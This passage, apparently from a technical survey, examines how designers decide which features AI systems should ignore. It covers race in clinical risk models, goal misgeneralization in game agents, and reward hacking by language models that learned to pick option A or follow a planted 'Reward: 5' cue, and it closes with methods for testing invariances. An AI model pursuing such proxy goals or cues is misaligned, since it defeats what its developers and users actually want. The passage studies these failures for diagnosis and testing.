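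A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants, probably because many Black participants with affected relatives didn't know about the cancer or had never told a clinician. An algorithm that ignores race treats the lack of a reported family history as equal evidence of low risk for everyone, and it underestimated the risk for Black participants. When Zink and colleagues added race, the Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic screened 1,000 people from that half, about 83 places would go to Black participants instead of White participants.

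Adding race improved the ranking of patients only slightly, from a 60.6% to a 61.3% chance that a person who developed cancer had a higher score than one who didn't. A designer who looked only at that improvement might conclude that race was irrelevant and miss the change in who gets screened. Race mattered here because it changed what another feature meant, so it would also be a mistake to ask only whether race has a biological effect on cancer.

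Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients whose cancer might return after surgery. Their models flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. The table compares a model without race and ethnicity to one with them. Net benefit weighs recurrences caught against false alarms and is given as a percentage of the best possible result.

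| Patients | Recurrences missed (%), without → with | False alarms (%), without → with | Net benefit (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 → 7.9 | 69.1 → 64.1 | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3 → 7.0 | 65.0 → 74.9 | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0 → 9.2 | 70.0 → 75.7 | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0 → 1.6 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 65.7 → 67.5 |

Khor and colleagues conclude that adding race made the model fairer by several measures, including missed recurrences. Judging from the groups' sizes and recurrence rates, each model missed about 34 recurrences in total. Adding race shifted roughly ten of these misses from the other groups to White patients. It also widened the largest gap in false alarms between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 points and lowered the net benefit for both Black and White patients. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so the result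 for Black patients could easily be due to chance.

They relate the dispute to two ideas of fairness. One is that patients with the same clinical characteristics should get the same care, which favors leaving race out. The other is that a disadvantaged group should get more resources so that its health outcomes catch up, which favors including race if nothing else captures the disadvantage. The figures show how much each group would lose under each policy, but a designer still has to choose between the two ideas.

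### Lung function

Lung tests compare the air a person can breathe out with a predicted normal value. Older equations predicted lower normal values for Black people, so the same result looked healthier if the patient was Black. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended equations that don't use race, which in effect average over the groups.

The factual case for leaving race out is stronger for lung function than for the kidney or cancer equations. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality regardless of race, and that adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events. Staff of the Veterans Health Administration argue in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* that race is a poor proxy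 for the more likely causes of lower lung function, such as childhood pollution and nutrition. If those causes damaged a person's lungs, a lower "normal" value hides the damage. In one group of patients, the race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%, according to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*.

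Removing race from lung function equations has large effects, because employers and benefit agencies also use lung function tests. The same reclassification could increase one Black worker's disability payment and disqualify another from a job. Managed Healthcare Executive's *How Switching to Race Neutral Lung Function Equations Would Affect Disease Classification* reports national projections by Diao and co-investigators. Annual disability payments would rise by $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $524 million for White veterans. The change would also disqualify 754,000 more Black people from firefighting jobs, while 1.27 million more White people and 181,000 more Hispanic people would qualify.

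## How these errors differ from goal misgeneralization

Most failures described so far began with a designer's decision about which features should count. A system with a correct reward can also respond to the wrong features, as in goal misgeneralization, where it competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. The two problems can produce the same behavior but need different remedies, since rewriting a correct reward does not fix goal misgeneralization.

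### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, giving it 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

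An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it in passing, so the raw success rate can mislead. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests that this small difference may arise only because the agent avoids monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked more directly by making the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before.

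A little variety in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

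A second game shows the same failure with a feature that matters only some of the time. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. The coffee robot trained with empty cups has a similar problem that also stems from limited conditions, but the error arose in the designer's reasoning rather than in the agent's learning.

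### Scoring the bad behavior

A footnote in Langosco and colleagues' paper describes a simple way to distinguish these errors from goal misgeneralization, which is to score the bad behavior with the stated specification. A high score means the specification is at fault, while a low score means the system is pursuing something else.

"High" must mean high relative to the best score available in the same situation, and the shortfall from that best score is the regret. With the laptop weight w at zero, the coffee robot's short route has the best score available, so a robot that carries a full cup past the laptop has no regret. The error is the designer's declaration that the laptop doesn't matter. An agent that runs past the coin scores 0 when 10 was available, so its regret is 10 and the error isn't in the reward.

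An agent with a misgeneralized goal can score worse than one that does nothing. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow a partner that visited them in that order. When they replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.

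A low score can also come from incompetence. When Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. The diagnostic therefore also needs to check whether the system still acts capably. Langosco and colleagues ask whether pursuit of some goal explains the behavior better than a fixed rule with no goal. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could do the intended task after a little tuning. Neither definition specifies how low the score must be.

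Even specialists can misjudge whether a reward is wrong if they look only at the agent's behavior. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, sets the reward for falling into a pit at 20, above the 7.774 at which the pit becomes the best destination. The agent went to the nearest pit in all ten training runs, and a separate calculation confirmed that this was optimal. The tool's creators had earlier blamed a bad reward in a different case, where the written reward did not make the pit the best choice. They could tell the cases apart only by computing the optimal policy and comparing it with the agent's behavior.

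The score must also come from the stated reward, not the system's own estimate of it. Training in CoinRun produces a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. A developer who relied on the critic would have recorded the failure as a success.

With a learned reward model, a developer has to apply the diagnostic twice. Suppose a chatbot pads its answers and the reward model scores them highly. The policy is then doing what its training rewarded. The developer then has to ask how the human raters would have judged the padding. If they would have liked it, the fault is in their judgements or instructions. If not, the reward model generalized incorrectly from correct labels, one stage before the policy was trained.

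That second step can be hard. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They leave open whether this was goal misgeneralization. The model might have learned to be informative from harmless questions and carried that over to harmful ones. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred that answer.

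One system can have both problems, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out. The models that Gupta and colleagues trained to answer as if the user had voiced no opinion come close. When such a model rejects a correct opinion, its consistency loss is low, so the fault lies in the decision that opinions should never count. When the model follows a wrong opinion at the end of the prompt, where training never put one, the loss is high. (This is a failure to generalize, though perhaps not the pursuit of a different goal.)

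### Four combinations

A system can fail by learning to ignore a feature that matters or by not learning to ignore one that doesn't. Either failure can result from an error in the specification or from goal misgeneralization.

| | System ignores the feature | System responds to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matters | Failure. From the specification: the laptop, with w = 0. From misgeneralization: the coin, once it moves. | Correct |
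| Feature does not matter | Correct | Failure. From the specification: padding, under a reward model that favors length. From misgeneralization: shields, once the monsters are gone. |

A system that ignores something important may have been given the wrong specification or may have learned the wrong goal, and its behavior alone doesn't show which. The CoinRun agent ignores the coin, which it should respond to, and responds to the end of the level, which it should ignore. A system can also behave correctly for a bad reason, as the CoinRun agent did during training, when it went to the right place every time because the coin was always at the end of the level.

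### When randomizing helps and when it harms

Randomizing the coin's position works because it breaks the link between the end of the level and the reward. In effect, the designer uses the training levels to declare position irrelevant. Any declaration that a feature is irrelevant can be wrong. For example, random cropping trained image networks to label wheels as cars.

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with an upper and a lower lane. A coin worth 10 points lies at the left or right end, and a fire burns along one whole lane. The lower lane is slightly longer, so taking it subtracts 1 point. Running through the fire subtracts 6 points from the true score, whether or not the designer's reward includes this damage. In the test level, the coin is on the left and the fire is in the upper lane, so the best path is left along the lower lane, with a true score of 9.

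Each row below gives a policy that does as well as possible in its training levels, and what that policy does in the test level.

| Training levels | Charge for fire | Path in test level | Stated score | Best stated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always right, fire always in lower lane | 6 | Right, upper | −6 | 9 | −6 |
| Coin and fire both random | 6 | Left, lower | 9 | 9 | 9 |
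| Coin and fire both random | 0 | Left, upper | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Coin always right, fire random | 0 | Right, upper | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| Coin and fire both random, fire disguised by random colors | 6 | Left, upper | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If everything stays in the same place during training, the policy "go right along the upper lane" gets full reward but fails badly when the layout changes. Randomizing the positions of the coin and the fire during training prevents this failure. Randomizing the fire's position does no harm as long as the reward includes a penalty for fire, because the agent then has to find out where the fire is.

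If the designer treats the fire as irrelevant and sets no penalty for it, the same randomization teaches the agent to run straight through it. The agent then gets the highest possible score under the stated reward, so the diagnostic correctly identifies the reward as the source of the error.

When the coin's position is fixed and there is no penalty for the fire, both errors occur. The agent's true score is −6, 15 points below the best possible. Randomizing the coin's position would raise the score by 10 points, to 4. To recover the other 5, the designer would also have to penalize the fire.

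The last row shows a limit of the diagnostic. The designer believes that color is cosmetic and recolors everything at random, so the agent can no longer recognize fire and takes the shorter lane. The stated score is low, which correctly indicates that the reward is sound. But the designer still caused the failure by wrongly treating color as irrelevant, this time in the training levels. After a low score, developers should therefore check which features they randomized before they blame the learning algorithm.

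### Why training data may not reveal the goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. For example, the environment is ambiguous between "get the coin" and "reach the end" if the coin is always at the end. The paper's lemma concerns a training method that might return any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the stated goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, the method may return an agent that pursues the other goal in new conditions. Neither perfect feedback nor more data of the same kind can rule out that agent, because it is also optimal in training.

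Language models provide a close parallel to CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. On 135 new problems with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. After training on shuffled options, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right.

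Some of these models could still do the mathematics. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct solution and then selected a wrong option, usually A, in 66% of its answers. A stricter check of the final number put the share at 19%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so ambiguous data doesn't always cause the failure.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on mathematics, but two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small general-knowledge test. Randomizing a feature late in training, and in only one subject, may not stop a model from relying on it in other subjects.

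An ordinary accuracy test can miss the problem. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on questions where a note reading "Reward: 5" always accompanied the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions. Without the note, accuracy averaged 72% to 78%, which would give a developer little reason for concern.

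Telling two of these models to ignore the note hardly helped, as they still followed it 97% and 100% of the time. Making the note unreliable in training worked much better. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B followed a misplaced note 94.6% of the time if the note had always been right in training, but 5.3% of the time if it had been right only half the time. Jia and Wu caution that following a cue doesn't show that a model has an internal goal. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require one, since it concerns only which goal the behavior is consistent with.

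### Searching for the levels that tell goals apart

Even data that distinguishes the goals may still be too rare to matter. In Monster Gridworld, the 25-step agent sometimes ate apples and never earned a point for a shield, so its data did distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why this may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the true and proxy goals conflict in only a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. Real training stops short of the best average score, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the proxy policy.

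One alternative to maximizing the average score is to minimize the largest regret over all levels, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. An adversary looks for the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere. A policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret is provably also within ε of the optimum on any mix of levels from the same set, assuming the agent can observe the whole level.

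They tested this in three maze games. The cheese usually lay in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and in the third the agent collected keys to open chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a fixed mix of levels, misgeneralized in the corner and chest games until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest combination pursued the right goal in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

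That combination used a solver to calculate the best possible score in each level, which developers usually can't do. A practical version estimates the best score from the highest one the agent has reached in that level. In the chest game, one method using this estimate did worse than ordinary training, probably because the agent seldom reached a high score by chance, so its estimated regret was small. The adversary also needs a way to find the informative levels, and if training never generates them, it can find them only by editing other levels.

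Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is right in these rare levels, and acknowledge that it may not be. This assumption matters for declared invariances because a minimax-regret method trains an agent to pursue the stated reward more faithfully, including its mistakes. In the corridor where the reward has no penalty for fire, an agent that runs through the flames has zero regret, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting those levels. An agent that goes around the fire has a regret of 1, so training would remove its caution. Such mistakes in the reward are likely in unfamiliar terrain, such as the lava in Inverse Reward Design.

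### Predicting which goal a system will learn

Friedl and colleagues' lemma covers methods that might return any agent that does well in training. Real methods favor some agents over others, and may do so predictably. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Some had one goal throughout, such as a red cross, and others had one goal followed by another. They then put each agent in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts.

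The agents had fairly coherent preferences even between objects they had never trained on. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring one more often. These predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color did. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on a second.

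To predict these preferences from the training history alone, the researchers give each feature a value and add up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until they add up to a target total, and more salient features take a larger share of the increase. The predicted chance of choosing object A over object B is σ(value of A − value of B), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

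Suppose the target is 5 and shape takes four times the share that color does. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 4 and "red" a value of 1. Between a black cross and a red ring, the agent should choose the cross about 95% of the time, if it reaches either. Further training on a black ring gives "ring" 4 and "black" 1. The earlier values don't change, so the first goal persists. If the second goal is instead a black cross, that object already has a value of 4 and needs only 1 more, so "cross" rises to 4.8 and "black" gets 0.2. This matches another pattern in the experiments, where an existing value for a shared feature reduced learning about a new one.

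The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in sequence. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

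All of these agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm in simple mazes, and the researchers trained each one only once, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other systems. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape.

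## Testing a declared invariance before deployment

Before deployment, a designer who has declared a feature irrelevant can check whether the declaration is valid, meaning that the feature makes no difference to what people want, and whether the trained system complies, meaning that it ignores the feature. A coffee robot with w = 0 complies perfectly, because its score stays the same wherever the laptop stands, as long as the route and its duration don't change. This compliance is no evidence that the declaration is valid, since the laptop's owner may still care.

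Compliance tests are easier to automate than validity tests because they need only the system and a way of changing its inputs, while validity tests need evidence about people. Developers may therefore be tempted to run only compliance tests. But complying with a false declaration does harm, as it did in the provably robust digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

### Asking people about matched pairs

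The most direct test of validity is to show people pairs of cases that differ only in the feature and have them rate both. For the coffee robot, each pair could be two videos of the same trip, one with the laptop 5 centimetres from the cup and one with it 40 centimetres away. The cup could be full in some pairs and empty in others. The raters should not know which feature is being tested.

Changes that designers believe are harmless often fail such a check. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning rather than only the final answer. They altered solutions to mathematics problems in three ways that should not affect correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting confident words such as "clearly". Three annotators then checked 500 altered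 solutions without knowing which alteration each contained or how the models had scored it. They found that 1.1% of the solutions with confident words were invalid, as were 3.6% of those with restated steps and 11.3% of those with reordered steps. The invalid reorderings arose mostly because the software had missed a dependency between steps, and a reward model would have been right to lower its score for them.

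The question put to the judges has to match the declared invariance. These annotators checked whether the reasoning was still sound, which is enough if the score is meant to measure correctness. Their answers would not show that readers like a solution equally well with and without the repetition.

### Setting an equivalence margin

Suppose judges rate 20 pairs of coffee trips on a 10-point scale. On average they rate the trip with more clearance 0.3 points higher, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.4 to 1.0. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a difference of a full point, so the result doesn't show that clearance is irrelevant. A designer who treats "no significant difference" as proof of irrelevance is more likely to reach that conclusion with less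 data, because smaller studies produce wider intervals.

In an equivalence test, the designer assumes that the feature matters unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, they choose a margin δ, the size at which an average difference would start to matter. They conclude that the feature is irrelevant on average only if the 90% confidence interval for that difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. If the true difference is as large as the margin, they will wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time.

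With δ = 0.5, the declaration fails on the 20 pairs because their 90% interval, −0.3 to 0.9, extends past 0.5. If the designer collected 200 pairs and found an average difference of 0.1 with the same spread, the interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.3 and the declaration would pass. When the true difference is zero, about 77 pairs give an 80% chance of passing. Halving δ quadruples the number of pairs needed.

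The margin should depend on how the weight affects behavior. On the original coffee table, any w below about 5.7 leaves the robot on the short route, so weights of 0 and 3 lead to the same behavior. On a table where the detour takes only half a second longer, the threshold falls to about 1.4. The margin should also be tighter if a policy will be trained against the score, because optimization can turn a slight preference into a large change in behavior, as happened with answer length.

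### Features that matter only occasionally

An average difference can pass an equivalence test even if the feature matters a lot in a few contexts. If laptop clearance is worth 10 points on 1% of trips and nothing on the rest, the average difference is 0.1, well inside a margin of 0.5.

The designer therefore also needs to look for individual pairs in which the feature matters. If it matters in 1% of trips, the chance that 100 random pairs include none of those trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The designer needs about 300 pairs to bring that chance below 5%.

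| Share of contexts where the feature matters | Chance that 100 random pairs miss them all | Pairs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that judges notice every pair in which the feature matters. If they notice only 70% of them, the designer needs about 430 pairs for the 1% case. Judges can also object by mistake, so it helps to have several people recheck any pair that draws an objection.

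If judges object to none of n random pairs, the designer can be 95% confident that judges would object in less than about 3/n of contexts. With 300 pairs, that limit is 1%, so judges could still object to about 100 of a robot's 10,000 trips.

Deliberate sampling needs far fewer pairs than random sampling when somebody can guess where the feature might matter. If one trip in 100 involves a full cup, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain about one full-cup trip. Suppose the designer samples full-cup trips separately, and clearance matters on a fifth of them. Then 14 pairs give a better than 95% chance of finding at least one trip where clearance matters.

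### Testing for a symmetry in existing data

Data such as ratings of past trips often contain no matched pairs, but designers can still use such data to test a declared invariance before building it into a model. Christie and Aston (2022), in *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, compare each record with the one that most resembles its altered version.

For the coffee robot, the test would take a rated trip, move the laptop on paper, and find the recorded trip closest to the result. If the laptop's position is irrelevant, the two ratings can differ for only two reasons: the trips are not quite identical in other respects, and ratings are noisy. The designer must supply a limit for each. V is the most that the true rating could change between two trips that far apart, and p is the chance that noise alone produces a gap of at least t. The test then counts how many of m comparisons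 satisfy

|rating 1 − rating 2| − V ≥ t

If the invariance holds, this count should be no higher than chance would produce with m tries and probability p. If noise exceeds the threshold 5% of the time, the designer would expect about two large gaps in 40 comparisons. Noise alone would produce six or more only 1.4% of the time, so six would be good evidence that the laptop's position matters.

This kind of test also covers the decision to leave a feature out. Christie and Aston (2023), in *Estimating Maximal Symmetries of Regression Functions via Subgroup Lattices*, point out that a zero weight in a weighted sum is a symmetry, because changing that feature doesn't change the sum. They also save work by testing small claims first. Once the data refute "the laptop is irrelevant", nobody needs to test "the laptop and the phone are both irrelevant".

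One run of the 2022 test on 6,131 images of handwritten digits took 75 seconds on a laptop. The test correctly found that mirroring matters for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. But Christie and Aston had labelled the mirrored versions of those digits as wrong, so the test recovered a human judgement that was already in the data. It also found no violation when they turned 6s and 9s by 90 degrees, although two such turns make a 6 into a 9. Each test used images of a single digit, so the test on 6s included no 9s that could have contradicted the symmetry.

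Noise can also hide a false symmetry. In one set of simulations, the test detected the false symmetry in at least 97% of runs with little noise and 1,000 data points, but in at most 9% when the noise was as large as the function's range. Christie and Aston warn that a high p-value is not strict evidence of symmetry. No finite sample can establish an exact symmetry, because some asymmetric functions are arbitrarily close to any symmetric one. Christie and Aston suggest testing whether the asymmetry exceeds a threshold δ, which would work like an equivalence margin, but leave that to future work.

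### Why such tests need assumptions

Christie and Aston's test compares only average ratings. Suppose every judge gives a trip 5 points when the laptop is in one place, but half give it 1 and half give it 9 when the laptop is in another. The average is the same, but the laptop's position matters to the judges. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) tests whether the whole distribution of outcomes stays the same.

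They show that this is a question of conditional independence. Once everything else about the trip is known, the laptop's position should give no further information about the rating. The statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no test can check this without assumptions when the other features vary continuously. If a test keeps its false alarm rate to 5% in every situation where conditional independence holds, it detects any given violation at most 5% of the time.

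No two trips match exactly, so ratings that seem to depend on where the laptop stood might instead depend on a minute detail of the trip's duration, such as its sixth decimal place, that happened to track the laptop's position. That is absurd in practice, but only an assumption can rule it out, such as that ratings change smoothly with duration. Christie and Aston's limit V is such an assumption. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, found the 2023 version of Christie and Aston's assumptions too restrictive for their own experiments.

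The randomization test of Chiu and colleagues relies on a different assumption. Applied to the coffee robot, it would keep the ratings and all the other features fixed and redraw the laptop's position for every trip, using the probabilities that each position had given those other features. After B redraws, the p-value is

(1 + number of redraws at least as extreme as the real data) / (B + 1)

If two of 99 redraws are at least as extreme, the p-value is 0.03. The designer now has to know how the laptop's position depended on everything else. With old data, they have to estimate this from similar trips, and the false-alarm rate is then reliable only in large samples. If they had chosen the position by tossing a coin before each trip, they would know it exactly. This is a strong reason to collect new data with the feature assigned at random, even when there is plenty of old data.

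### Asking the person who gives the demonstrations

Demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person ignored the laptop out of indifference or inattention. In the model that Merker and colleagues use, the probability that a person demonstrates a route τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the route, θᵢ is its true weight, and βᵢ is the person's attention to it. A weight of 10 with attention of 0.1 therefore produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 1 with attention of 1.

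Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, begins with a variance test. People who pay attention to a feature tend to keep it steady. Suppose five demonstrations pass the laptop at 5, 12, 20, 33 and 40 centimetres, a variance of about 210. To judge whether that is high, they simulate people who do and don't pay attention to each feature and record the variances each group produces. If a variance of 210 is eight times as common among people who ignore the laptop, and the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this person ignored it is 8/9. The method makes this comparison for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

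The variance test cannot show why the person neglected the feature, so the robot uses a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations with that in mind. The learning algorithm then assumes high attention to the laptop in the new demonstrations and low attention in the old ones, and fits a single set of weights to both. Because the person is assumed to be attending to the laptop in the new demonstrations, a steady clearance there indicates that they care about it, and a widely varying one indicates that they don't.

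In simulation, the robot received ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five targeted ones. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, the method recovered the true reward better than asking about random features did. Height above the table was a partial exception, because demonstrations that ignored it happened to score well on it anyway. The method's advantage was smaller for some pairs of neglected features.

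The study with 12 people is weaker evidence that the method can test a declaration of irrelevance. Merker and colleagues told the participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. The robot's question always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step. The small improvement after a question depended on the assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations made the learned reward worse by 0.017 on the normalized scale. When the researchers applied the assumption to all conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Asking still changed what people did. Participants mostly reported emphasizing the feature that the robot had named, while those who had only watched the robot move often misidentified its problem.

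The method can still miss a feature that matters. The language model that first filters the features is instructed to mark a feature as unnecessary if its effect is unclear, so the robot never asks about the doubtful cases. A feature can also vary little because the setting never allowed it to vary, for instance if the laptop was always in the far corner. The variance test would then tend to count the feature as one the person paid attention to, even if they ignored it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would test the declaration more directly.

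No question will help if the feature isn't on the robot's list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) uses physical corrections to detect missing features. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop and no combination of the known features explains the push well, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it outward until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions. The robot uses these movements to learn a function that is high near the laptop and falls with distance, and adds it to the reward. A designer could look for unexplained corrections in supervised trials, since they suggest that the specification has left something out.

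### Testing whether the system complies

Metamorphic tests check compliance by changing an input in a known way and comparing the two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct score. The output should stay the same in an invariance test and move in a particular direction in a directional test. If the coffee robot should ignore apples, moving the apple should leave the score of a given route unchanged, while tilting the cup should lower it. Scores from language models can vary between runs, so the tests need a tolerance for noise.

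*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to pairs of answers from RewardBench. Some are nearly invisible, such as swapping a letter for an identical-looking one from another alphabet. Others are paraphrases, typing errors or irrelevant additions. Wu and colleagues mainly compared rankings rather than scores, because even a harmless-looking change may deserve a different score. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer might make its style slightly worse, but doing it to both answers should not change which one is better.

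All ten reward models lost accuracy. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the better answer always puts its result in a box and the worse one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had evidently come from recognizing the format. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

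They also trained a reward model to be invariant to paraphrase. For an answer y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

with α = 10. The table gives accuracy in percent for this model and for one trained without the extra term. "Altered" covers all the applicable transformations, most of which are not paraphrases.

| Type of question | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: altered | Invariant: original | Invariant: altered |
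|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The gap between original and altered accuracy shrank in every category, and the invariance extended to changes not used in training. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose in three categories. But on safety questions, the invariant model did worse on both versions, and the gap narrowed only because original accuracy fell further. A developer who reported only the gap would count that as an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse on safety questions because their training data lacked safety examples. When the two reward models were used to select a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot, a judge model rated the invariant one's results better in up to 59% of comparisons.

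Shihab and colleagues ran their three alterations on 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| Process reward model | Correlation of score with correctness, before | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4 | 32.8 | 6.5 |
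| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 13.9 |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8 | 30.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Simple arithmetic explains how restated steps can raise a score. If a model averages its scores for k steps, and somebody adds m more, the average changes by

m/(k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)

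If a solution's four steps average 0.6, adding two safe restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.7, an increase of one sixth with no new reasoning.

The average change across all solutions can hide this effect. Restated steps lowered Math-Shepherd's average score slightly, by 0.027, so a test of the average would have found no inflation. Yet more than a fifth of the solutions gained over 10%, and the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.381 to about 0.253. The results for reordering need more caution because the annotators checked only a sample. Some invalid reorderings probably remain in the data, and those would deserve lower scores.

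### Why an invariance test needs a partner

RLHFlow-PRM looks by far the most robust model in the table, but its scores barely track correctness in the first place. Shihab and colleagues also conclude that it has little signal to lose. A model that gave every solution the same score would look even more robust, because it would pass every invariance test.

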